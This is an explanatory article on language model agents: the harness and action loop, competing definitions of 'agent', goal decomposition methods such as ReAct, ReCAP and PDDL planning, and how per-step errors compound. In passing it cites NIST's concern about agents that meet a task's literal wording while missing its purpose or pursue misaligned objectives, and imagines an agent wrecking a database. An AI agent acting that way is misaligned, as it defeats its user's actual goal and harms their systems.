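# How language model agents break goals into steps, and how this can be misused

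## What a language model agent is

A language model agent is a computer system that works toward a goal by carrying out a series of actions chosen by a language model. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding ordinary software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a program, searching the web, or sending an email. The software then returns the results to the model so that it can choose the next action. Programmers call this software the harness, or the scaffold.

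Coding agents, which read, change and test software, are the most familiar kind. Others answer customers' questions or operate a web browser. The idea of an agent and much of its vocabulary are decades older. Researchers working on robots around 1970 had already given precise meanings to "action", "goal" and "plan".

### Actions, goals and plans

Automated planning is the search for a series of actions that leads from the current situation to a desired one. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) explains planning terms with the example of a person who is at home behind a locked door, without keys, and needs to end up outside with them.

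A state describes the situation at one moment. Here it consists of three yes-or-no facts (whether the person is inside, whether the door is locked, and whether the person holds the keys), so there are eight possible states. An action changes the state. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can be performed, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and a plan is a series of actions that achieves the goal.

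| Action | Precondition | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get keys | No keys in hand | Keys in hand | No keys in hand |
| Unlock | Door locked, keys in hand | Door unlocked | Door locked |
| Exit | Inside | Outside | Inside |

The person has no keys at the start, so they can't unlock the door yet. The plan is therefore to get the keys, unlock the door and exit. Holding the keys is a subgoal, a result the person has to reach on the way to the goal. A plan can fail if its actions are described incorrectly. In this example, the only precondition for "exit" is being inside, so a shorter plan of getting the keys and exiting passes every formal check even though the door is still locked.

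Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, introduced this way of describing actions for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. Each action carries a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, an action *a* is possible when *s* satisfies its preconditions, and it produces the new state

*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Everything on neither list stays as it was, so the programmer need not write down that a robot crossing a room leaves the boxes in their places. Nilsson and Fikes also kept the description of an action, which the program uses while it looks for a plan, apart from the routine that physically moves the robot. Language model agents have the same division.

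Searching through actions one by one soon takes a lot of computation. In a haulage problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million possible instances of the single action "load". Hierarchical task networks, which date back to a 1975 planner, reduce the search by storing knowledge about how to break large tasks into smaller ones. The system can execute a primitive task directly, but it must first split a compound task using a rule called a method. For example, "leave the house" is a compound task, and one method replaces it with getting the keys, unlocking the door and exiting. The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) represents the result as a tree, with compound tasks at the branching points and primitive tasks as the leaves.

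Someone has to write the planner's methods, and the planner depends on how carefully they do it. In 2000 an international planning competition disqualified SHOP, a well-known hierarchical planner, because faults in its hand-written knowledge led it to produce plans that did not solve the problems. A language model doesn't need hand-written methods. When asked to fix a bug, it can draw on its training to propose smaller tasks. However, this approach gives up the formal check that the smaller tasks together accomplish the original one.

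### The loop

Classical planning assumes that the planner knows the starting state completely, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing else changes the world in the meantime. An agent at work on a company's software can count on none of this. A file may not contain what its name suggests, a command may fail, and a colleague may edit the same file an hour later. Language model agents therefore act in a loop and look at each result before the next choice:

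1. The harness assembles the context, meaning the text that the model can take into account for one decision. It usually holds the goal, general instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model produces text that either proposes an action, in a format the harness can read, or declares the work finished.
3. The harness carries out the action.
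4. The harness adds the result, which may be an error message, to the context, and the loop starts again.

The loop ends when the model marks the work as finished, when the harness reaches a limit on time or money, or when a person stops it.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing login test. The model first proposes running the test, and the harness returns an error that mentions an expired date. The model then proposes opening the file named in the error, then changing one line, then running the test again. If the test passes, the model reports success. If a different test now fails, the model chooses its next action based on that failure. Each decision and the action that follows it make up one step, and the full record of steps and results in one attempt is the trace.

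The model itself only produces text. If it outputs an instruction to delete a file, the file is deleted only if the harness has a tool for deleting files and runs it. In the terms of Nilsson and Fikes, the model works with descriptions of actions and the harness holds the routines. The list of tools therefore determines which tasks are primitive for a given agent. Tool calls are also where a developer can block an action, record it or ask a person for approval. Even a short list can permit a great deal, because a single tool that runs arbitrary commands lets the agent do almost everything a computer can do.

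The US standards institute NIST includes the same two parts in its description. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with scaffolding software (the harness), which gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Researchers sometimes use "agent" more narrowly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks, uses the word for only the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as something around the agent. The narrower definition helps engineers work out which part to improve, but the broader one is safer for judging a product or an incident because it includes the tools and permissions.

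The model and the harness also contribute separately to performance. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and that the harness is often what limits an agent. A test result attributed to the model may therefore depend a good deal on a harness that other users will not have.

### Task length, context length and memory

People often describe an agent as good at "long" work without saying what makes the work long. Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that researchers tend to treat as one.

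Task length is the number of decisions or actions, one after another, that it takes to get from the starting point to the finished task. It belongs to the task and its surroundings, whoever attempts it. The surroundings include the available actions: booking a flight may take thirty clicks on a website or one request to an airline's booking system, so step counts are comparable only between similar sets of tools. (A time horizon, by contrast, is a measure of an agent: the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a stated reliability.)

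Context length is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and it depends on the model and the infrastructure that runs it. The system as a whole has lasting memory if information from one step or session is still available at a later one. The harness can keep that information in a notes file or a database, or further training can change the model itself.

Context length, memory between sessions and task length can vary independently. An agent with a short context can complete a very long task if the harness keeps summarising earlier steps, though a summary may omit a detail needed at step 200. Another system may accept a whole book as input but retain nothing between sessions. A third may store a user's preference for aisle seats for months but never handle a task of more than two steps. A longer context does little for an agent that loses yesterday's decisions unless the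 harness also stores those decisions and adds them back to the model's input.

### Where the definitions disagree

AI agents have no single agreed definition. The oldest and broadest official one is in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, which defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* sets a similar minimum, requiring that an agent can receive and process input from its environment and act on it, for instance by calling a software function. The Commission adds that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model, and that it is difficult to be more precise because the term has no legal definition. Singapore's 2026 governance framework, as summarised by Mondaq, defines agentic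 systems by their ability to plan across several steps to achieve specified objectives.

One disagreement is over whether an agent must choose the order of its own steps. In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the order in advance and the model fills in the content. For example, it might summarise a complaint, assign it to a department and draft a reply. In an agent in the stricter sense, the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. A workflow can branch too, but only where the programmer foresaw the branch. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) draws on a similar distinction by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on "the prior knowledge of its designer" instead of on what it observes and learns. NIST's word "discretionary" also fits the stricter sense. Many commercial products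 combine the two by letting the model choose its own steps within one stage of a fixed sequence, and sellers may use "agent" for either kind of system.

Writers also disagree on whether agency is a yes-or-no property. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven official and policy frameworks and argue that most of them wrongly treat autonomy as a sliding scale. In their view, a system becomes an agent when its architecture changes from producing one output to running a loop with tools, regardless of how advanced the model is. They argue that a very large model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can write to a database.

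Other authors grade agents along several dimensions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes levels of goal complexity and levels of generality, which range from agents built for one narrow job to agents that move between domains. Two other common dimensions are autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person approving or correcting it, and the reach of an agent's effects, which may be limited to a test folder or include a bank account.

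Osmond and Jego are right that the loop is a real threshold, and that a better model alone does not cross it. But knowing that a system runs the loop tells us little about its risk, since an agent that can read one calendar and an agent that can move a company's money both run it. Osmond and Jego want regulators to look at permissions, sandboxing (confining a program to a sealed-off area), instructions and the code that runs the loop. At least the first two come in degrees, so it makes sense to ask first whether there is a loop, and then how much the agent can do with it.

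Sources define "autonomous" differently. ISO/IEC defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. By that definition, a coding agent that works unattended all night on a bug its user described would be only automated. NIST calls the actions of such systems autonomous without requiring that capability, and Russell and Norvig use the word in a third sense. In a product description, "autonomous" may mean that nobody approves the steps, that nobody scripted them, or, rarely, that the system can change its own goal.

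The meaning of "agentic AI" is no more settled. NIST uses the term as another name for AI agent systems. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally uses it for several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work over longer periods with little supervision, and treats a single agent as something simpler. The European Data Protection Supervisor makes a similar distinction. Osmond and Jego reject that distinction, arguing that one model with tools and a goal already runs the loop that creates the distinctive risks.

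### Three test cases

The table shows how the definitions differ when each is read as literally as possible and applied to a thermostat, a chatbot that answers one question, and a coding agent.

| Wording | Thermostat | Chatbot, one answer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC: senses, responds, acts toward its goals | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| European Commission: processes input, executes actions that may affect the environment | Meets the minimum, but lacks the typical model | Probably not | Yes |
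| NIST: generative model plus software with tools for discretionary actions | No | No | Yes |
| Osmond and Jego: plans and executes several steps through tools, in a loop | No | No | Yes |

The ISO/IEC definition covers a thermostat, because a thermostat senses the temperature, switches the heating and has a target. This is a reason to want a narrower definition. A thermostat has one fixed response to each reading and never takes one step to make another possible. If agency comes in degrees, a thermostat scores close to zero on goal complexity and generality, even if it runs for years without supervision.

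The chatbot is harder to classify. Its reply is an output, but calling that an action on the environment is a stretch. NIST explicitly excludes chatbots that aren't set up to act autonomously, as well as systems that only look up documents before answering. If the same chatbot is given a web search tool, and the model reads the results and chooses whether to search again, it becomes an agent by the test of the loop, although it looks the same to the user. It would still fall outside NIST's request, which covers systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. Changing one setting can therefore turn a product into an agent by the loop test, so a label such as "chatbot" is poor evidence of whether it is one.

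The coding agent meets every criterion, though coding agents differ in how much they can affect. An agent that edits a copy of the code and waits for a person to accept the changes can affect much less than one that can put its changes straight into a running service.

### What depends on the answer

According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category, and the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. These rules include the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also applied to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. A system's properties matter more than whether it is called an agent. The Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is classed as a model with systemic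 risk, which brings further duties for its developer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) does not consider the lack of a legal definition a major obstacle and names four properties that raise the regulatory risk: calling tools autonomously, planning in several steps, interacting with an environment and adapting along the way.

Responsibility for an agent is harder to assign. Osmond and Jego describe a company that downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can obtain and run), puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Act distinguishes the provider of a system from the deployer who uses it, and here the deployer has built most of what makes the system an agent. If the agent wrecks the database, an inquiry that examines only the model will overlook the permissions and the lack of an approval step.

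An investigator can start by asking whether software or a person chose and carried out the successive actions. If a campaigner asks a chatbot for fifty comments and posts them by hand, the campaigner has used AI but not an agent, and the evidence is in the chat history and the campaigner's accounts. If a system chose where to post, read the replies and adjusted, the main evidence is the trace. The investigator also needs the list of tools, the instructions and the name of whoever ran the harness.

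### Goals without wants

"Goal" is a technical term here. For Nilsson and Fikes, a goal was a logical formula that had to become true, and a thermostat's goal is a number on a dial. A language model agent's goal is usually a sentence in its context. ISO/IEC say in their standard that they do not intend words such as "knowledge" and "decisions" to anthropomorphize AI systems. Osmond and Jego are stricter. They criticise the UK's data protection regulator for describing agents as systems that plan and reason, since a language model, they write, "executes probabilistic inference". Yet the definition they assemble from developers' documentation describes agents as "perceiving context" and planning. It is hard to describe what these systems do without such verbs.

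The definitions describe how a system is built and what it does. They leave open whether an agent wants anything, and using or avoiding these verbs doesn't settle that either. A more practical question is whether an agent's actions serve the goal its user gave it. NIST's list of security risks includes models that follow the literal wording of a task but miss its purpose, or that pursue misaligned objectives in some other way. An investigator can look for signs of this in a trace without deciding whether the agent has desires.

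## Turning a goal into a plan

An agent can determine that it has finished only if its goal includes a test. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state and a checkable completion criterion. A request such as "sort out the export bug" contains neither.

Suppose a customer reports that a program for exporting invoices to a spreadsheet always leaves out the last invoice, and the developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug and publish the fix. The goal is reached when a new test exports several invoices and finds all of them in the file, the older tests still pass, and customers can download a new version that contains the change. The new test should also fail on the old code, because otherwise it isn't testing the reported bug.

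Some goals have no solution, and agents are poor at noticing this. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a hidden formal description. The models recognised the impossible tasks in under 10% of attempts, although they almost never gave up on a task that had a solution. Whoever sets the goal should therefore allow "this is impossible" as an answer, and limit the steps the agent may take or the money it may spend in case it never gives that answer.

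### Whether to split the goal

Many tasks need no written plan. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a single planning call for a complex task can use up to 4,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process and developers pay for), which can be more than an agent without a plan uses for an entire simple task. If a task recurs, a person can write the plan once by hand, as *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) suggests.

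A plan can also make an agent perform worse. In *From Coarse to Fine* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote plans for smaller models to follow. In ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, the model Qwen2.5-7B completed 72% of one set of tasks without a plan and 56% with one. But in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4o's plans raised the same model's average score from 0.31 to 0.42 out of 1.

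The evidence for planning is stronger on tasks that agents otherwise fail. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) ran an agent without a separate planner on 381 tasks on simulated websites, using five models that each attempted every task five times. The agent failed 158 of the tasks on all 25 attempts. Agents with plans then solved 45 of these at least once. But those agents used many combinations of models and plan formats, and together they made nearly 200 attempts at each task, so some of the 45 successes may be due more to repeated attempts than to planning.

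Zambrano and colleagues also separate two things that a success rate mixes together:

success rate = share of tasks solved at least once × share of attempts that succeed on those tasks

The best single combination tested solved 10.7% of the hard tasks at least once in five tries. On the tasks it solved, 47% of its attempts succeeded, so its overall success rate was about 5%. A user who can run the agent five times and check the results would care most about the 10.7% figure, while the 5% figure is the relevant one for someone who gets only one attempt.

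### The whole plan or the next step

The two basic methods differ in how many actions the model chooses before it sees a result. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes both in the same notation, where *q* is the goal, *a*₁ the first action, *o*₁ its result, and π the model.

To plan everything first, the harness calls the model once, and the model writes the complete list of actions from the goal alone:

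(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) ~ π(*q*)

The sign ~ means the model may give a different answer on another call. The harness then carries out the actions in order without calling the model again. An action can refer to a result that does not exist yet. For example, to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, the model can plan to look up Google, look up Instagram, find the parent company of whatever the second action returns, and compare the two companies.

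If action *k* fails, the harness sends the model the goal and the record so far, and the model writes a new plan for the remaining work:

new plan ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ)

*AdaPlanner* (2023) was an early system that revised its written plan from feedback in this way. Many later comparisons tested complete plans without replanning. Otani and colleagues suspect that the method's reputation for being brittle comes more from this omission than from planning in advance.

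ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the basic agent loop with written reasoning added before each action. It plans only one step ahead:

*a*ₜ ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

ReAct remains a common default. It calls the model at every step, while the alternative is to replan only after a failure. ReAct therefore uses more model calls, but it gives the model a chance to notice problems that do not cause an error. After a failure, both methods give the model the same information.

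### Splitting as the work proceeds

On a long task, a ReAct agent's early reasoning ends up far back in its context or drops out of it, so the agent may lose track of the goal. Several later methods keep a plan but fill in the details only when the agent needs them.

ADaPT, which Archiki Prasad and colleagues published in 2023, splits a task only after failing at it. An executor first tries the whole task. If it fails, a planner divides the task into smaller ones for the executor to try, and divides those again if the executor fails at them. The system therefore makes no planning calls for parts the executor can already do. However, the agent discovers that a step is too big by getting it wrong, which is a much more serious problem when the step is emailing every customer than when it is a task in a simulated kitchen.

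Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAP*, combine planning ahead with constant revision:

1. The model writes an ordered list of subtasks.
2. The agent takes only the first item. If the item is a single action, the harness carries it out. If it is larger, the agent returns to point 1 with that item as its goal.
3. Once the item has succeeded or failed, the harness puts the rest of the list back into the context, beside the latest result.
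4. The model revises the list, and the agent continues until nothing is left on it.

Putting the list back matters because the harness deletes old messages, typically after 64 exchanges. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o in a simulated kitchen, on recipes whose minimum number of actions ranges from 10 to 82. When every action finished immediately, ReCAP completed 70% of the attempts, ADaPT 40% and ReAct 38%. When some food took time to cook and the agent could do other work meanwhile, ReCAP completed 53%, ADaPT 14% and ReAct 24%. ReAct often got stuck in loops. With a lettuce on the cutting board, it repeatedly stacked an onion on the lettuce and took it off again, while ReCAP moved the lettuce.

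ReCAP's advantage over ReAct shrinks on short tasks. In a fact-checking test where most questions took fewer than ten actions, both scored 63.5%. On ALFWorld, ReCAP scored 91% to ReAct's 84%, but running the 134 tasks cost $118 with ReCAP, compared with $38 for ReAct.

A list also forces subtasks into an order, even if they are unrelated. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Task-Decoupled Planning, which uses a graph instead. A supervisor model divides the goal into subtasks and records the dependencies between them. In the invoice example, correcting the code and drafting a release note could proceed separately, and publishing would depend on both.

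Once everything a subtask depends on is complete, a planner writes a short plan for it and an executor carries out the plan. Both receive only the subtask's description, its own record and the results it depends on, which saves tokens. If a result contradicts the plan, the planner rewrites the plan for that subtask only. After each batch of subtasks, the system checks whether the graph still makes sense and adds, removes or rewrites unfinished parts.

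Local repair works less well when the subtasks share a constraint. On a travel-planning test with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, Li and colleagues' agent met 32.5% of the users' hard constraints, compared with 15% for ReAct, but fewer than 1% of its itineraries met every requirement. Part of the reason may be that a trip's budget covers both the flight and the hotel, so a planner handling only the hotel cannot stay within it unless the graph passes on the price of the flight.

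### One bug fix, three methods

Fixing the invoice bug takes six actions: find the export code, write the new test, correct the code, run all the tests, raise the version number and publish. If publishing fails because somebody has already used that version number, the agent has to pick another number and publish again, for a total of eight actions. The total is the same whichever method the agent uses, but the number of model calls differs.

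With ReAct, the model chooses each of the eight actions in a separate call and needs one more call to declare the work finished.

With a complete plan, the model produces all six actions in the first call. The harness can run most of them as written, but the test and the correction depend on the code that the first action finds, so the model writes each in a separate call. When the version number is rejected, the model plans the last two actions in a fourth call. A script checks the end state.

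With ReCAP, the model starts with a list of two items, "correct the program" and "publish it", and splits each item into smaller steps when the agent reaches it. The model revises the current list after every action and every completed item.

| Method | Calls up to the failed publication | Calls afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plan, replanning on failure | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| ReAct | 6 | 3 | 9 |
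| ReCAP | 9 | 4 | 13 |

These call counts don't measure cost, because a call that writes a whole plan produces more text than one that picks a single command. ReCAP's extra calls help little on a task this short.

The example also suits the complete plan because the failure produces an error message. If the agent instead wrote a faulty test that passes even on the old code, nothing would trigger replanning, and the harness would publish a version that may still contain the bug. A ReAct agent could run the test before changing the code and see that it passes, though it might ignore that result. The developer can protect a complete plan by adding an action that runs the new test on the old code and stops if it passes. Because publishing is hard to undo, it also makes sense to require a person's approval before that step.

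### Searching among alternatives

Unlike the methods described so far, which follow one line of action at a time, Tree of Thoughts (2023) explores several. The model proposes a few partial solutions, rates them, extends the most promising and returns to an earlier one if it reaches a dead end. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that this method used about ten times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly, without clearly succeeding more often.

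Tree of Thoughts relies on the model's own evaluation of each branch. Many of its successors try out actions and use the results. *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally* (Kumar, Khatri and Karande, 2026) describes an agent that first divides the goal into subgoals and then searches for actions within each one. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations and spends more effort on those that have gone well. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the agent completed 65% of 100 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 24% for subgoals without search, 28% for search without subgoals, and 19% for ReAct.

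Splitting a goal into subgoals can make planning much easier because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. If there are *b* possible actions at each step and the task takes *d* steps, a full search covers about *b*ᵈ sequences. With five actions and twelve steps, that is about 244 million. If the task is split into three subgoals of four steps each, the search covers only 3 × 5⁴ = 1,875 sequences, provided that the subgoals are well chosen and the agent can solve them separately.

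This kind of search requires that the agent can undo what it tries. A coding agent can test three fixes in separate copies of a program and keep the best one, but it can't undo the effects of releasing a version to customers.

### Handing the search to a classical planner

Classical planners search well, but they need a formal description of the problem. LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the language model write that description and a classical planner find the plan. The usual format is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists the preconditions and effects of each action, much as STRIPS did. The resulting plan is correct for the problem as written, but a missing precondition still leads to a faulty plan, as in the example of the locked door.

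Later systems therefore check and repair the description. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) run the model's description through a planner and a validator. For up to four rounds, their system uses the error logs to choose a specialised prompt for repairing the fault, such as a syntax error or a missed time limit. On PlanBench, a set of formal planning puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49% of the problems in each category alone and 90% to 100% with the system. On a trip-scheduling test, where the hard part is fitting dates and flights together, it solved about 5% alone and 3% with the system.

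Another approach is to have the model write a program that solves every problem of one type. *GenePlan* (2026) improved such programs over many generations, and they reached an average plan-quality score of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the classical planner Fast Downward, which had 30 minutes per problem. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) reports that model-written programs compete with classical planners on easy types of problem.

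None of this helps much with the invoice bug, because nobody can list in advance the effects of every possible change to a program. Formal planning suits work with a fixed set of well-understood actions, such as routing deliveries or scheduling machines.

### Full plans compared with single steps

Otani and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of complete plans and step-by-step planning. They gave four models about 3,000 questions that required several lookups in a database or in Wikipedia. Both methods had the same tools and worked examples, and agents using complete plans could replan after a failure. In 17 of the 20 pairings of a model with a question set, the two methods' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. Complete plans typically needed a third to a half as many input tokens as step-by-step planning. Much of the reduction comes from sending the tool descriptions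 less often, since a step-by-step agent receives them again with every call.

The other three pairings gave mixed results. On two sets of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points lower when it worked step by step than when it wrote complete plans. Working step by step, it repeated an identical lookup in about a third of those questions, compared with under 2% with complete plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out the whole remaining plan pushes a model to change its approach instead of retrying the last action. But Qwen3 scored about ten points higher on the Wikipedia questions when it worked step by step.

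These questions were well defined, and a failed lookup was usually easy to detect because it returned nothing. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to keep its advantage in exploratory work, where an agent has to find out what is there before it can plan. Debugging often starts with this kind of exploration, so a coding agent could investigate step by step until it finds the cause, then write a complete plan for the fix and release.

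Agents that choose their actions as they go can also fail on tasks that a plan written in advance would solve. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan in advance, but no agent acting through tools solved more than 40%. In principle, agents acting through tools should do at least as well, because they can read the task, write the same plan and then carry it out. But they mostly made changes without first checking the current state, and a single impossible action ended the attempt. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and now old, so the percentages do not describe the strongest agents.

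Replanning at every step, even when nothing has failed, had mixed results in Zambrano and colleagues' web tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash both planning and carrying out the steps, replanning solved 9.5% of the hard tasks at least once, and 39% of attempts at the tasks it solved succeeded. A fixed numbered plan solved fewer tasks (5.7%) but did so more reliably, with 53% of attempts succeeding. The overall success rates were therefore 3.7% with replanning and 3.0% with the fixed plan. When the planner wrote its fixed plan as a short narrative instead of a numbered list, the overall rate rose to 5.5%, so the wording of the plan mattered more here than the freedom to revise it. Qwen2.5-VL generally did better with checklists, so developers have to test plan formats with the particular model they use.

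### How much detail a plan needs

A plan for the invoice bug could read "fix the export, then publish", or name every file and command. To compare levels of detail, Tan and colleagues trained a small planner to write plans with one, two or three levels, each adding detail to the one above. Their method, AdaPlan-H, trains the planner to choose the number of levels for each task. The table shows average scores out of 1 when a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, carried out the plans.

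| Plan | Chores, familiar | Chores, new | Science, familiar | Science, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Two levels | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Three levels | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| AdaPlan-H (adaptive) | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

More detailed plans usually helped. The adaptive planner did best on the chores, but a fixed three-level plan did slightly better on the science tasks. Adapting the level of detail is therefore mainly useful for avoiding long plans for simple tasks, and the evidence that it also improves results is weaker.

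Too little splitting can make a long task fail. When Zhang and colleagues limited ReCAP to two levels on a cheeseburger recipe, it never succeeded. With three levels it succeeded in 10% of attempts, with four in 60%, and with no limit in 80%. At the other extreme, *M-Plan* (2026) reports that a system that gave the model new guidance at every action used especially many tokens and succeeded less often than one that gave hints selectively. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that elaborate splitting can leave a step with instructions that no longer match what it has to do, so the right amount depends on how uncertain the task is. It also depends on how often the model makes mistakes at a given step size, which the next section covers.

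### Can language models plan at all?

Most of these methods assume that a language model can produce a workable plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that it cannot do so by itself. They pointed out that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is, so it can't be carrying out the long search that some problems require. They held that models recall what plans usually contain, such as the typical steps of organising a wedding, without working out whether the steps conflict.

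Their experiments supported this at the time. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans reached the goal without errors. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of a set of block-stacking puzzles, but none after the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names. Changing names does not affect a classical planner, so the drop suggested that the model was retrieving familiar plans. Letting GPT-4 check its own answers worsened its results on a problem similar to map colouring, because it discarded correct solutions. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed having the model suggest plans and using separate, reliable software to check them and send back the errors.

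As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with the classical planner Fast Downward and concluded that the models still needed a classical planner alongside them. Later results were very different. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems like those in an international planning competition, gave them to models without tools, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best classical planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps.

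Corrêa and colleagues also repeated the test of names by replacing every meaningful word with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, but GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle types, so what it learned about them in training may have helped. On the four types it did not recognise, it lost only seven problems in total. In Kambhampati and colleagues' 2024 table, no model solved more than 5% of PlanBench's disguised block-stacking puzzles. La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved 97%.

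The general claim that language models cannot plan is therefore no longer true. The argument that they cannot plan because they spend a fixed time on each token is also no longer convincing, because newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and write more for harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more tokens on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

Planning ability still varies widely between models, as GPT-5.4's weak unaided scores on PlanBench show. Recent studies may also test older models. For example, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model.

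Kambhampati and colleagues advised checking plans with separate software, and that advice has held up better than their claim about models' ability to plan. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 problems unsolved, and a plan from a language model isn't guaranteed to be valid. Classical planners solved some of the same problems in seconds on a single processor core, using a tiny fraction of the energy. A coding agent that runs tests after each change already follows the advice to use a separate check.

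Formal puzzles also come with a complete starting position, but real software tasks do not. The plan for the invoice bug was sound but failed because nobody had checked which version numbers were already in use.

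## Choosing how small the steps should be

A sound plan can still fail when the agent carries it out. An agent that takes many steps has many chances to make a mistake, and on some tasks a single mistake spoils the result.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent does each step correctly with probability *p*, its per-step success rate. If all *s* steps of a task must be right, mistakes at different steps are independent, and the agent never repairs one, its probability of completing the task is

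P(success) = *p*ˢ

If the agent succeeded at each step 99% of the time, it would complete an eight-step task like the invoice fix 92% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formula also gives the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Setting *p*ˢ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives *s* ln(*p*) = ln(0.5), so

*s* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

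| Per-step success rate | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When *p* is close to 1, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests made up of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% barely changes a score on single questions, but it doubles the length of task an agent can complete.

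### Failure per minute of work

Steps in real work are hard to count. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) instead measures tasks by how long they take human experts, using data from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' results with those times. Ord proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

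Under this model, the task length an agent can handle with success rate *q* is ln(*q*)/ln(0.5) times its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. The ratio is about a quarter instead of the predicted third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

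If the failure rate is constant, splitting a task does not by itself reduce the risk of failure. An hour of work carries the same risk as six ten-minute pieces that must all succeed. Smaller steps help only if they make the work inside each step more reliable, or if they give the harness more chances to catch mistakes.

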